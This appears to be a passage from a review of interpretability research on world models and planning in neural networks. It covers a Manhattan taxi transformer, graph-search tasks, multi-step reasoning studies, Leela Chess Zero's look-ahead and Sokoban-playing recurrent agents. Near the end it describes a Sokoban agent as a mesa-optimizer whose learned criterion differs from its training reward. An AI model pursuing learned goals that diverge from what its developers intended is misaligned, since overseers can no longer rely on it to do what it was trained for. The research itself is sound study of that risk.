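In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied the internals of the original 48-layer random-walk model. They found a feature for each intersection by averaging the model's activity over many visits there and subtracting its overall average activity. On new rides, they identified the taxi's current intersection by finding the average that best matched the activity in layer 18. This was correct at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

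To test whether the model uses these features, the researchers "teleported" the taxi. Suppose the taxi is one block south of its destination, so the right move is north. The researchers subtracted the feature for that corner and added the feature for a corner one block west of the destination. If the model relies on its encoded position, it should now move east. In 200 such cases, the model made the right move for the new corner 93% of the time. It made that move only 8% of the time when the researchers used the features of random intersections, and never without the edit. In a larger test, the edit worked in more than half of the cases for 94% of intersections.

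A list of corners isn't a street map, so Beckmann and colleagues also tested whether the model represents where each street leads.

- **Steering test.** They inserted an intersection's feature into an otherwise averaged prompt, gave the model a move, and measured which intersection's feature grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of 8,934 streets, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3%.
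- **Probing test.** They trained a linear probe for each of the eight directions to predict where that move would lead. On intersections left out of the training, the probes were right 89.2% of the time, even though the queries included moves that the taxi did not make.

The probing test shows that the model's activity contains this information, and the steering test adds some evidence that the model computes with it.

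The model also tracks its position as it moves. When the researchers erased the positions recorded at earlier moves, the share of current positions they could identify fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping the last six positions brought it back to 91.7%. Erasing the record of the moves themselves made almost no difference, so the model evidently computes its current position from recent ones rather than by retracing the whole route.

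### How the taxi loses its place

The model stores 4,516 intersection features in a small part of its activity, where about 244 dimensions account for 90% of their variation. The features therefore overlap, and activating one partly activates others. Usually the signal for the taxi's true position is much stronger than this interference. If the signal weakens or the interference grows, the signal for a wrong intersection can become the strongest, and the model may then output a move that is legal there but not at the true position.

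Many of these mix-ups are harmless because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar features. If the model confuses two corners that both allow only north and east, its next move will still be legal, and it can then use its record of recent positions to correct the mistake. In the taxi model, this grouping exists alongside an accurate map and makes navigation more reliable, although Vafa and colleagues had treated such grouping as a sign that models lack the underlying state.

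The serious errors happen mostly when the taxi is deep into a ride and still far from its goal, which Beckmann and colleagues defined as at least 60 moves taken and at least 20 to go. Such situations make up 0.1% of the training data. In rides like those behind the strange map, they make up 5.4% of situations but account for 57.4% of illegal moves. The destination in those rides is typically 32 moves from the start, compared with 9 in training.

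Two direct tests supported the diagnosis. Weakening the position signal and adding noise to healthy states made the model choose illegal moves. Clearing the noise from failing states cut the probability of illegal moves by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

The distance to the destination also explains the compression scores. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes to the same corner, and the model had the correct position at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination, the score was 0.98 for destinations up to four moves away and 0.17 for those more than 60 moves away. The test was meant to check whether the model recognised that two routes had reached the same place, but for this model it mostly measured how hard the rest of the journey was.

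Detours hurt performance in a similar way. A single forced move didn't noticeably weaken the position signal, but repeated ones pushed the taxi away from its goal and into situations that training had almost never covered.

If a weak signal causes the errors, strengthening it should reduce them. To strengthen the signal, the researchers added the correct intersection's feature after every move, then repeated the original tests.

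| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rides with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |
| Successful rides with detours on 75% of moves | 63.1% | 71.9% |

The repair removes only about a quarter of the failures on the detour test. Some of the remaining failures may have a different cause. In a separate run of 10,000 detoured rides, the model made an illegal move in 25.6% and stopped in the wrong place in 10.7%. Beckmann and colleagues found a "give-up" feature that promotes stopping late in a ride when the goal is still distant, and correcting the model's position may not switch it off. The repair also left the interference in place, so a more thorough repair might have removed more failures. The repair tested here relies on someone outside the model who knows where the taxi is, so it is evidence about the cause rather than a practical fix.

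### The goal compass

The model has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a circular feature that encodes the direction from the taxi to its destination. They found it by sorting rides into 16 groups by that direction and averaging the model's activity in each group. On new rides, they could read the direction from this feature with a typical error of 18.1 degrees.

The compass controls where the taxi goes. When the researchers set it to a chosen direction at every move, the taxi followed that direction over 12 moves, again with a typical error of 18.1 degrees. When they removed the compass, the share of rides that reached a destination 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%, but more than 99% of moves were still legal. Removing a random feature of the same size had no effect.

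The model therefore seems to choose moves by adding two influences:

$$\text{score}(a \mid s, g) \approx L(s, a) + C\big(\theta(s, g),\, a\big)$$

*L* is the push from the feature for the current intersection *s*, which favours legal moves strongly enough to rule out nonexistent streets. *C* is the push from the compass, which favours moves close to the direction *θ* of the goal *g* and mostly determines which of the remaining moves is picked.

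The compass meets the behavioural test for a goal parameter because changing it alone redirects the taxi while the rest of the model keeps the moves legal. But it is a limited goal parameter. It encodes a direction rather than a destination, so a taxi with its compass fixed on north keeps heading north.

Following a direction isn't search either. If the destination is two blocks west but the only open route starts by going east, a planner would compare routes and drive east. The two terms above would favour west as long as any westward street was legal. No known part of the model's mechanism predicts where a candidate route will end and compares it with another. The street tests show that the model represents where each move leads, which a planner would need, but Beckmann and colleagues did not find that the model uses this information to look several moves ahead.

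Navigating by compass direction is also easier in Manhattan than in the mazes that other researchers have used to look for planning, because Manhattan's streets form a fairly regular grid. The model also doesn't have to take a short route to succeed. In one test, its routes averaged 3.7 times the shortest length, as expected after training on random walks. When the researchers adjusted a separate feature that controls how directly the taxi heads for its goal, the average fell to 1.26 times, and 88.6% of rides still ended at the destination. The model can therefore produce reasonably direct routes without any known search.

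Prediction alone gives a model a reason to develop a compass. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) works out the best possible predictions for a random walk on an open grid that must end at a known target. If the target is *x* blocks east and *y* blocks north, and the walker has *τ* steps left, the probability that the next step is east is

$$P(\text{east}) = \frac{1}{4}\left(1 + \frac{x+y}{\tau}\right)\left(1 + \frac{x-y}{\tau}\right).$$

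For a target four blocks east, this comes to 56% with eight steps left but only 28% with 80 steps left, barely above the 25% for a walk with no target. The best prediction depends only on the distance and direction to the target and the number of steps left, so a predictor can be perfect without comparing routes. The taxi model's task is harder because the streets are irregular and the length of the walk is unknown, but the direction to the target still provides much of the information needed.

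### Why the shortest-path models had weaker maps

The shortest-path data seems more likely to produce a planner, because a search algorithm generated every route in it. Beckmann and colleagues ran the same measurements on all three original models.

| Measurement | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
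| Intersections where teleportation usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Next intersection predicted correctly by the street probes | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections whose exact set of legal moves is readable | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Median error when steering by the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Successful rides with detours on 75% of moves | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

All three models can navigate, but only the random-walk model has a good internal map by these measures. The amount of training doesn't easily explain the gap. The noisy-path model has the same architecture as the random-walk model and processed more tokens in total (about 8.4 billion, compared with 4.7 billion), although it saw fewer distinct routes.

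A likelier reason is that predicting random walks requires learning more about the streets. A random walk may leave a corner by any exit, so a model has to learn every exit to predict the next move well, while for a shortest route it only has to learn the best one. The Othello networks differ in the same way. The one trained on random games scored 0.98 on Vafa and colleagues' compression test, and the one trained on championship games scored 0.

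The shortest-path model may encode more about its position than the table shows. A trained probe identified the position 92.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the averaging method. But teleportation succeeded 20.5% of the time with the probe's directions, compared with 35.5% with the averaging method's. The model clearly has information about its position, but nobody has found a form of it that reliably controls the moves.

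A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained GPT-2 models on four-by-four grids with new place names each time. A model trained on random walks developed a map-like code and, from layer 8 of 12, no longer depended on the list of past directions. Models trained to produce shortest paths depended on that list in every layer. One of them scored perfectly on the kind of problem it was trained on but found only 3.6% of straight routes across a five-by-five grid. Further training on random-walk examples improved its results, but it still depended on the list.

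Longer training also helps. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained smaller models for six passes over the same random walks, because performance was still improving after the single pass used in 2024. With random detours on 75% of moves, the success rate was 85%, compared with 74% for the original model. It reached 95% when they also trained the model to predict its own next internal state. By Beckmann and colleagues' measures, the smaller models' maps were about as good as the original's, but the smaller models lost track of their position on at most a third as many moves.

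### From failures to mechanisms

The random-walk and noisy-path models both failed the compression test, and both did worse when detours were frequent. The random-walk model had an accurate internal map but sometimes failed to track its position on it, while researchers could barely find a map in the noisy-path model. The tests correctly showed that neither model was reliable, but they could not show which part was at fault, so the two failures appeared to differ only in severity. Vafa and colleagues' conclusion about the map was therefore wrong for the random-walk model, but may be roughly right for the other two models.

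The detour test is no better at detecting a planner. A planner will fail the test if it loses track of its position. A model could also pass most of the test in Manhattan without comparing any routes, by always tracking its position correctly and moving in the direction of its destination.

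## Search and multi-step reasoning tasks

The taxi models show how hard it can be to tell which part of a mechanism caused a failure. Artificial problems make this easier because researchers control the graph, the training data and the number of steps. A model that fails a multi-step problem may have no general procedure for it, may run one unreliably, or may have too few layers to finish one before it answers. Different tests can support each explanation.

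| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| No general procedure | Train the same network in a different way | It now solves new problems of the same kind |
| A general procedure, run unreliably | Give the model the procedure and ask it only to carry out the steps | Errors remain, and they become more likely as the task gets longer |
| Too few layers | Add layers, run the same layers twice or let the model write out its steps | It solves longer problems |

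Letting a model write out its steps is the least clean of these tests, because writing can also help a model that makes slips.

### A graph with one decision

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a path-finding task with only one real decision. The task uses "path-star" graphs, in which several arms lead away from a central start.

```
      4 → 9 → 1
    ↗
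  7
    ↘
      2 → 5 → 8
```

The model receives the connections in random order (5→8, 7→4, 9→1, 2→5, 4→9, 7→2), followed by the start, 7, and the goal, 8. It has to write the path 7, 2, 5, 8. The numbers change from graph to graph, so memorised paths don't help.

The hard part is choosing between 4 and 2, but working backwards makes it easy. The only connection into 8 comes from 5, and the only one into 5 comes from 2, so the path must begin with 2.

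Language models normally learn by teacher forcing, in which they predict each token from the correct earlier tokens rather than from their own guesses. If the correct path includes 7, 2, 5, 8 in that order, the model has already received 7 and 2 when it has to predict 5, so it only needs to find the connection that starts at 2. It can predict 8 from 5 in the same way, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan called this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues.

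Once the model has learned the shortcut, only the first step still provides a training signal for looking ahead. That step requires a chain of lookups, and the model gets no useful signal unless every lookup is correct. With ten candidate operations for each of five lookups, training would have to find one combination out of 100,000 without any signal of partial progress.

The researchers trained two transformers and a Mamba model, which has a different architecture, on 200,000 graphs of each shape. The models fit the training data but did no better than guessing on new graphs of the same shape, with about 50% accuracy for two arms and 20% for five. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models almost always followed that arm to its end, except on some graphs with many arms.

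Teacher forcing weakens one argument for a shared planner, which is that predicting text by people who pursue goals may reward planning. During training, the model sees the correct preceding text at each step. This reveals most of each plan as it unfolds, and the model can often predict the rest by continuing from what it has seen.

### Training the same network differently

Later results suggest that the training method caused much of this failure. Bachmann and Nagarajan got models to solve the task by training them to write the path backwards, but this makes every step a single lookup, so the models no longer need to look ahead. They also hid the correct earlier tokens during training, which made the shortcut impossible. Most models then couldn't fit even the training data, but on some of the easier graphs, models learned to choose the right first step.

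*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained models to predict several tokens at once. On graphs with two arms of five nodes, predicting one extra token raised accuracy from 50% to 100%, although the models still wrote one token at a time when tested. In a simplified two-layer network, the first layer found the goal and the second found the node leading to it. On a harder task, finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, predicting seven tokens at once raised accuracy from 10% to 87%. DeepSeek-V3 and other leading models have adopted multi-token prediction, so failures of pure next-token training may not carry over to them.

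The training target matters too. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), a model that also learned the order of upcoming tokens solved graphs with five arms of length five, where multi-token prediction failed.

Ordinary teacher forcing can also work. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) let the goal during training be any node on an arm, so models also practised shorter versions of the problem. Small eight-layer models could then solve small graphs, though they struggled with longer or more numerous arms. Frydenlund argued that the difficulty lies in tracing an arm from end to end, not in planning. As evidence, Frydenlund reported that models trained to begin by pairing each arm's first node with its last succeeded in only 4 of 80 runs, even though the pairing involves no choice between arms.

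Written reasoning lets models solve still harder search problems. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model on graphs with ten arms of length ten, but the model initially earned no rewards. Adding easier graphs to the training data eventually enabled it to solve the hard ones.

The original result is therefore evidence that training can fail to produce a search procedure even when the network has the capacity to implement one. It doesn't establish a general limit on models trained by prediction.

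### Finding a path without searching

In those experiments, the model is given a new graph each time. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, instead trained a model to memorise the connections of one large path-star graph. They also trained it to name the first step towards the ends of 75% of the arms. For the other arms, whose full paths were not in its training data, it named the right first step with up to 100% accuracy, on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes.

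Tracing a path back through memorised connections should have been as hard to learn as before, but the model had an easier method. During training, nodes on the same arm had acquired similar vectors. Choosing the first step then only required finding the neighbour of the start whose vector best matched the goal's:

$$v^{*} = \arg\max_{v \,\in\, \text{neighbours of start}} \Phi(v)\cdot\Phi(\text{goal})$$

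Here Φ(*v*) is the vector for node *v*. Models failed the task when these vectors were frozen so that training could not rearrange them. The useful arrangement appeared even when a model trained only on single connections and never on paths.

Like the taxi's compass, this method indicates which option is closer to the goal. It works for any goal on the memorised graph, but it doesn't involve search. A model could appear to look ten steps ahead on a familiar map and still fail on a two-arm graph in its prompt, so a search test needs unfamiliar graphs.

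### A search that runs in parallel

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, tested whether a transformer can learn a search that works on almost any graph. Each problem gave the model a graph's one-way connections, a start and a goal, and the model had to name the next step on a path to the goal. They measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps the model must search from the start to find the goal. Ordinary random graphs rarely need a lookahead of more than one or two, so they built a "balanced" training set in which every lookahead was equally common and simple cues didn't help.

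A tiny six-layer model trained on 883 million balanced examples was nearly perfect on all the test sets, but a model trained on ordinary random graphs did poorly when the lookahead was long.

Saparov and colleagues traced the successful models' computations on 2,000 problems to find out how the models worked. They found that the model stores, for each node, a record of the other nodes that can be reached from it, and that each layer merges these records. Suppose a route runs from A through B, C and D to E. Once A's record includes C and C's record includes E, a single merge can add E to A's record. The distance covered can therefore double with each layer, and the model merges records for all nodes at once. The researchers found this algorithm in almost all the problems, but not in an untrained model.

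The algorithm is a general search procedure, not a bag of heuristics. Like a shared planner, it takes a goal as input and chooses a step based on where it leads. But the model had only one task, so the experiment could not test whether a model reuses such a search across tasks.

It also makes the limit on layers less severe than the Othello example suggests. A model can join two stretches of a route in any order, whereas each flip in Othello depends on the board before it. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that a transformer with *k* layers can look ahead

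$$1 + 2^{\,k-3} \qquad (k \ge 3)$$

steps at each move of a written search. This comes to 33 steps for eight layers and 1,025 for thirteen, although the layers must also be wide enough to represent every node. Too few layers is therefore an unlikely explanation when a model with dozens of layers fails on a small graph.

A search can be hard to learn even when a network is large enough to perform it. When Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models on larger graphs, the share of runs that mastered the training data fell towards zero. Larger models didn't learn 31-node graphs more reliably. Models needed fewer layers when they could write out a depth-first search, which follows one branch and backtracks at dead ends. But they still struggled as the graphs grew.

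Saparov and colleagues concluded that standard training won't teach transformers to search robustly, though they said much larger models might learn to. This conclusion extrapolates a long way from very small models. Ma and Sojoudi proved that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search and apply it to unseen graphs, given carefully chosen training data.

### Pattern matching and altered problems

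Other researchers tested whether language models have general procedures for arithmetic and school problems. The best-known early studies tested models that are long out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the arguments are still relevant.

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed that transformers solve multi-step problems largely by matching them to pieces of their training examples. They represented each problem as a graph of intermediate results. In 47 × 6, for example, the tens digit depends on 4 × 6 and the 4 carried from 7 × 6. They then counted how often the full calculation behind each result appeared in the training data. The counts were higher for problems the model got right.

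This correlation does not show whether the model has a general procedure. It is expected if the model lacks one, but a model that has one could also make fewer mistakes on familiar material.

Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned school maths problems into templates so that they could change the numbers or add clauses. Adding one clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer reduced accuracy by up to 65%, according to *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025). Mirzadeh and colleagues took such results as evidence that models rely more on patterns than on logical reasoning.

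The evidence from changing the problems was weaker than it first appeared. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examined the benchmark with open models under 30 billion parameters and found that using altered versions had no statistically significant effect. The effect of the irrelevant clause is also hard to interpret. School problems seldom include facts that don't matter, so a model with a sound general method might still assume it should use the clause, and correctly carry out the wrong calculation.

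### The Tower of Hanoi

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave puzzles of increasing length to models that reason in writing. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which need at least 127 and 255 moves.

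Critics raised two main objections. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that some of the study's River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs can't cross under the puzzle's rules in a boat with three seats. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) attributed the models' failures to the requirement to list every move. In a preliminary test, several of the models wrote a correct program for 15 disks in under 5,000 tokens. But this program is a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have recalled it.

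Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models had not reached their output limits. With eight disks, the models typically made their first mistake around move 40. This answers the objection, but an early mistake could still be an error in carrying out a known method.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested that possibility by putting a rule for every move in the prompt. They also labelled the disks in random order so that models couldn't recite a memorised solution. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew. On one of the problems from *Faith and Fate*, accuracy also fell as the length increased, even when the prompt contained the full algorithm.

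They proposed that small errors in attention build up until a wrong token wins. If *c* is the length of the task, *r* a noise rate and *q* roughly the number of ways to go wrong, the predicted accuracy is

$$a = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\;\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2},\; \frac{q}{2rc^{2}}\right),$$

where *γ* and Γ are the incomplete and ordinary gamma functions. When *q* = 2, this simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/*rc*²). With *r* = 0.0001, accuracy would be 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. A general procedure with a little noise could therefore produce what looks like a sudden collapse.

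Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks and three models, and it usually fitted well. The fit alone is modest evidence, because the formula has two adjustable parameters and a bag of heuristics might also do worse on longer inputs. The experiments that supplied the algorithm are stronger evidence.

The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where the errors followed no regular pattern. When the prompt made the model follow a specific digit-by-digit method, its accuracy fitted the formula. The researchers suspected that the model normally uses different methods for numbers of different lengths. If so, it follows a single procedure for addition only when instructed to.

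### How many steps models can carry out

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured execution separately from planning. They gave models a table of words with a number for each, then a series of words, and asked them to keep a running total. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of a perfect run falls to one half after about

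$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

steps. This gives 69 steps when *p* is 99% and 693 when it is 99.9%, so a small gain in reliability allows much longer runs.

The models did worse than a constant error rate would predict. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but without written reasoning, fewer than half its runs were still error-free after 15 steps. Models were more likely to make a mistake when their earlier answers contained mistakes. Written reasoning removed this effect, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one turn.

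Language models can complete even longer runs when the work is split up. The system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) completed the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves, by treating each move as a separate small task. This largely settles whether language models can carry out long procedures, but it is poor evidence that they plan, because a simple rule determines each move.

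Puzzles with many possible moves are more informative. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking solved 28.6% of 84 logic puzzles when it answered directly and 33.3% when it could make moves one at a time and check the board for broken rules. The small gain suggests careless moves were not its main difficulty. Newer models have replaced Opus 4.6, so these scores probably understate what current models can do.

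### Two-step questions

Two-step questions require a model to combine facts but not to choose between sequences of steps. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers Austin. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that features for Texas became active as an intermediate step. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. They also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so both a two-step procedure and a memorised shortcut contributed to the answer.

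Models trained only on ordinary text have difficulty with two-step reasoning. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt listed three people's birth years and, for each of three other people, which of the first three was born in the same year. The model then had to give the birth year of one of the second three. The largest transformers got about 50% right, compared with 33% for guessing, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt removed most of this advantage.

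In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced one cause of such failures in an eight-layer transformer. They trained it on artificial facts that work like "Dallas is in Texas" and "the capital of Texas is Austin", and on two-step questions that combined some of them. The model learned to answer new two-step questions only if their second fact was among those used in the training questions. It failed when the second fact had appeared only on its own, even though it knew both facts.

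By layer 5, the model had worked out the intermediate answer, which corresponds to Texas in this example. But it had learned to look up isolated facts in its lower layers, and the upper layers mostly turned the results into output. By then, the computation had already passed the layers that could look up the capital. An Othello model would have the same problem if it could calculate flips in only one layer.

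Zhang and colleagues then made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so that the model effectively ran the same four layers twice. The revised model could answer every type of two-step question, although it still had only eight layers' worth of computation. The original had therefore failed because its upper layers could not use what its lower layers had learned, not because it had too few layers. An ordinary transformer that planned several moves ahead in a single pass might similarly need copies of its search step in several layers.

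## Networks in which planning has been found

The search for planners in language models needs positive controls, which are networks known to plan. Without them, a failure to find a planner could just mean that the search method doesn't work. The best candidates are small networks trained on games and puzzles that are hard to solve without planning ahead. They are imperfect controls because nobody built a planner into them, so researchers first had to show that each network plans at all. The evidence is better for some networks than for others.

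### Looking ahead in chess

The chess program Leela Chess Zero combines a tree search with a neural network that suggests moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network is a 15-layer transformer with one token for each square of the board, and it picks a move in a single pass. It learned to predict the results of tree searches run by an earlier version. That makes it an amortised player, but it might still reproduce those results by looking ahead.

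The researchers tested the network on 22,500 puzzles that it could solve and a weaker network could not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. The researchers altered each board slightly so that the first move was no longer so good, then patched the network's activity on the altered board into its processing of the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Patching the most influential of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, lowered them by only 0.55 on average.

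A single attention head carries much of this information from the third move's square to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, deleting that connection lowered the log odds by over 1.5, a much larger effect than deleting the head's 4,095 other connections. Other heads follow the moves of one type of piece, such as the knight, and seem to compute what a piece could do from its future square. A simple probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

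Jenner and colleagues claimed only that the network looks ahead along one line of play, because they had not tested whether it compares several lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this on 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves. Patching the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as expected if it compares where the two lines lead. Cruz also found effects from the fifth move and weak traces of the seventh, counting both players' moves.

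The mechanism is quite specialised, however. The head that Jenner and colleagues identified matters most when the opponent captures on the square the first piece moved to, and more when the line ends in checkmate. Another head contributes more in lines without checkmate. But the first head responds to the same pattern of squares whether it occurs in moves one to three or moves three to five, which looks more like a reusable step than a memorised tactic. Cruz acknowledged that the experiments can't definitively separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

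### Good moves that the network discards

Finding a planner doesn't establish that it controls behaviour. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the activity after each of Leela's layers directly into a choice of move. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer gave the correct move but the final output was a different one. Most of these puzzles required a sacrifice, which the network usually replaced with a quiet move. The signs of look-ahead were still present. Patching the third move's square had a similar, somewhat smaller effect, and a probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy.

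The researchers suspected that the last layers favour safe moves, which are usually better in ordinary games. When they steered the network's activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. This supports their explanation, but puzzles reward aggressive play, so the steering might help even where no layer had found the answer. In a more general set of puzzles, the steered network also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before.

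A bag of heuristics and a look-ahead mechanism can therefore coexist in one network and give conflicting results. Someone who studied only Leela's mistakes might conclude that it can't find a checkmate two moves away, even though an earlier layer had already found it.

These chess experiments all kept the same goal, winning at ordinary chess, although steering changed how much weight the network gave to safety. A stronger test would change the rules or make losing the goal, and check whether the same look-ahead heads still helped.

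### A plan that researchers can read

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible. Researchers had long suspected that a type of network called a DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM) plans in this game, because it solves more levels when it has extra time before its first move.

A DRC is recurrent, meaning it feeds its activity back into itself. Its memory is a grid that matches the board, with a set of values for each square. Before every move, it runs the same three layers three times, and keeps its memory for the next move. It learns by model-free reinforcement learning and has no built-in search procedure or model of the game.

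In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) required a planner to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. For each square, they trained one probe to predict whether a box would leave and in which direction, and another to predict the direction from which the agent would arrive. When they drew these predictions as arrows, they usually formed routes from boxes to targets.

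To test whether the agent follows these routes, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the agent's memory to mark the short route as unused and to add an arrow at the start of the long one. When they edited the last layer, the agent walked the long route in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box along the long route in 80.6%. Edits of similar size in random directions worked in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively. In the examples shown, the agent filled in the rest of the new route without further edits.

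### How the plan grows and changes

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a DRC builds these routes. They examined all 96 channels of its memory, each of which holds one value per square, and found that 59, which they called path channels, store parts of the plan. For example, a high value in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier moves lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

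The plan changes through small sets of weights called kernels, which combine the values on neighbouring squares. In simplified form, the update is

$$p_d(x) \leftarrow f\Big(e_d(x) + \alpha\,[\,p_d(x-d) + p_d(x+d)\,] + \beta\, T_d(x) - \gamma \sum_{d' \neq d} p_{d'}(x)\Big).$$

Here *p*_d(*x*) is how strongly the plan favours pushing a box in direction *d* from square *x*. The first term, *e*, comes from the objects on the board and is positive near boxes and targets and negative at walls. The *α* term extends a straight route from the squares behind and ahead, the *T* term lets a route turn a corner, and the last term makes different directions on the same square compete. The function *f* keeps the values within limits.

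When a box has to travel down and to the right to reach a target, the *e* term supplies the first squares of a possible route at both ends. The extension kernels then lengthen the route forwards from the box and backwards from the target, usually in straight lines, because *α* is larger than *β*. If "down then right" and "right then down" are equally short, both routes appear at once. The competition term strengthens the one that is slightly ahead and suppresses the other. When the researchers deleted the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

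The same kernels also revise a bad plan. In one level, the route growing back from the target went straight at a junction, turned, and hit a wall. The wall produced a negative value, which weakened the route as it spread back to the junction. The other branch then grew and met the route coming from the box. When the researchers made the negative values at the wall positive, the agent's plan went straight through the wall. Across 512 levels, similar edits kept the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases for channels that store distant moves and in 48.9% for channels that store imminent ones.

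The agent's evaluation of routes is crude. It normally picks the shorter route because shorter routes connect first, but the strength of a route doesn't record its length. The researchers showed this by starting the agent with two partly finished routes, of 13 and 7 squares, each missing two squares. It chose the longer one. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, it chose the short one.

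Taufeeque and colleagues describe the agent as a mesa-optimizer, which seems fair by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. The agent develops alternative plans and chooses between them using a criterion it learned in training, which differs slightly from the training reward. Its goal parameter covers only the positions of the targets. Moving a target on the board redirects the plan, but the aim of putting boxes on targets is built into the kernels.

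This agent also shows that a planner can consist entirely of simple local rules. One kernel extends a route by a square, and another blocks it at a wall. Each update adds up weighted rules, as a bag of heuristics does, but its output is the input to the next update, so the rules together carry out a search. A list of what each kernel responds to would not reveal the search. The architecture also applies the same kernels to every square, whereas Othello-GPT had to learn its rule for A4 separately from its rules for other squares.

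### What extra thinking time buys

A kernel can extend a route by only about one square at a time, so a long plan needs many updates. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), six extra steps of computation before the first move raised the success rate by 4.7%. The stored plan became longer and more accurate during those steps. On the levels that the agent solved only with the extra steps, without them it pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early, which could block the other boxes.

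The agent also learned to delay acting while it plans. Early in a level, it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every move reduces its reward. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments, and giving it six extra steps of computation before its first move removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers trained versions with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, the agents replaced much of the circling with standing still.

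The 2024 study also looked for search and concluded, with low confidence, that the agent did not generate several plans and pick the best. A probe for the value of each plan failed, and the benefit of extra time did not match the work that a standard search algorithm would need. A year later, several of the same researchers found competing routes in the path channels of the same network. The strength of each route apparently represented its value. So even in a network with only 1.29 million parameters and a memory laid out like the board, a reasonable attempt to find a planner's parts can miss them.

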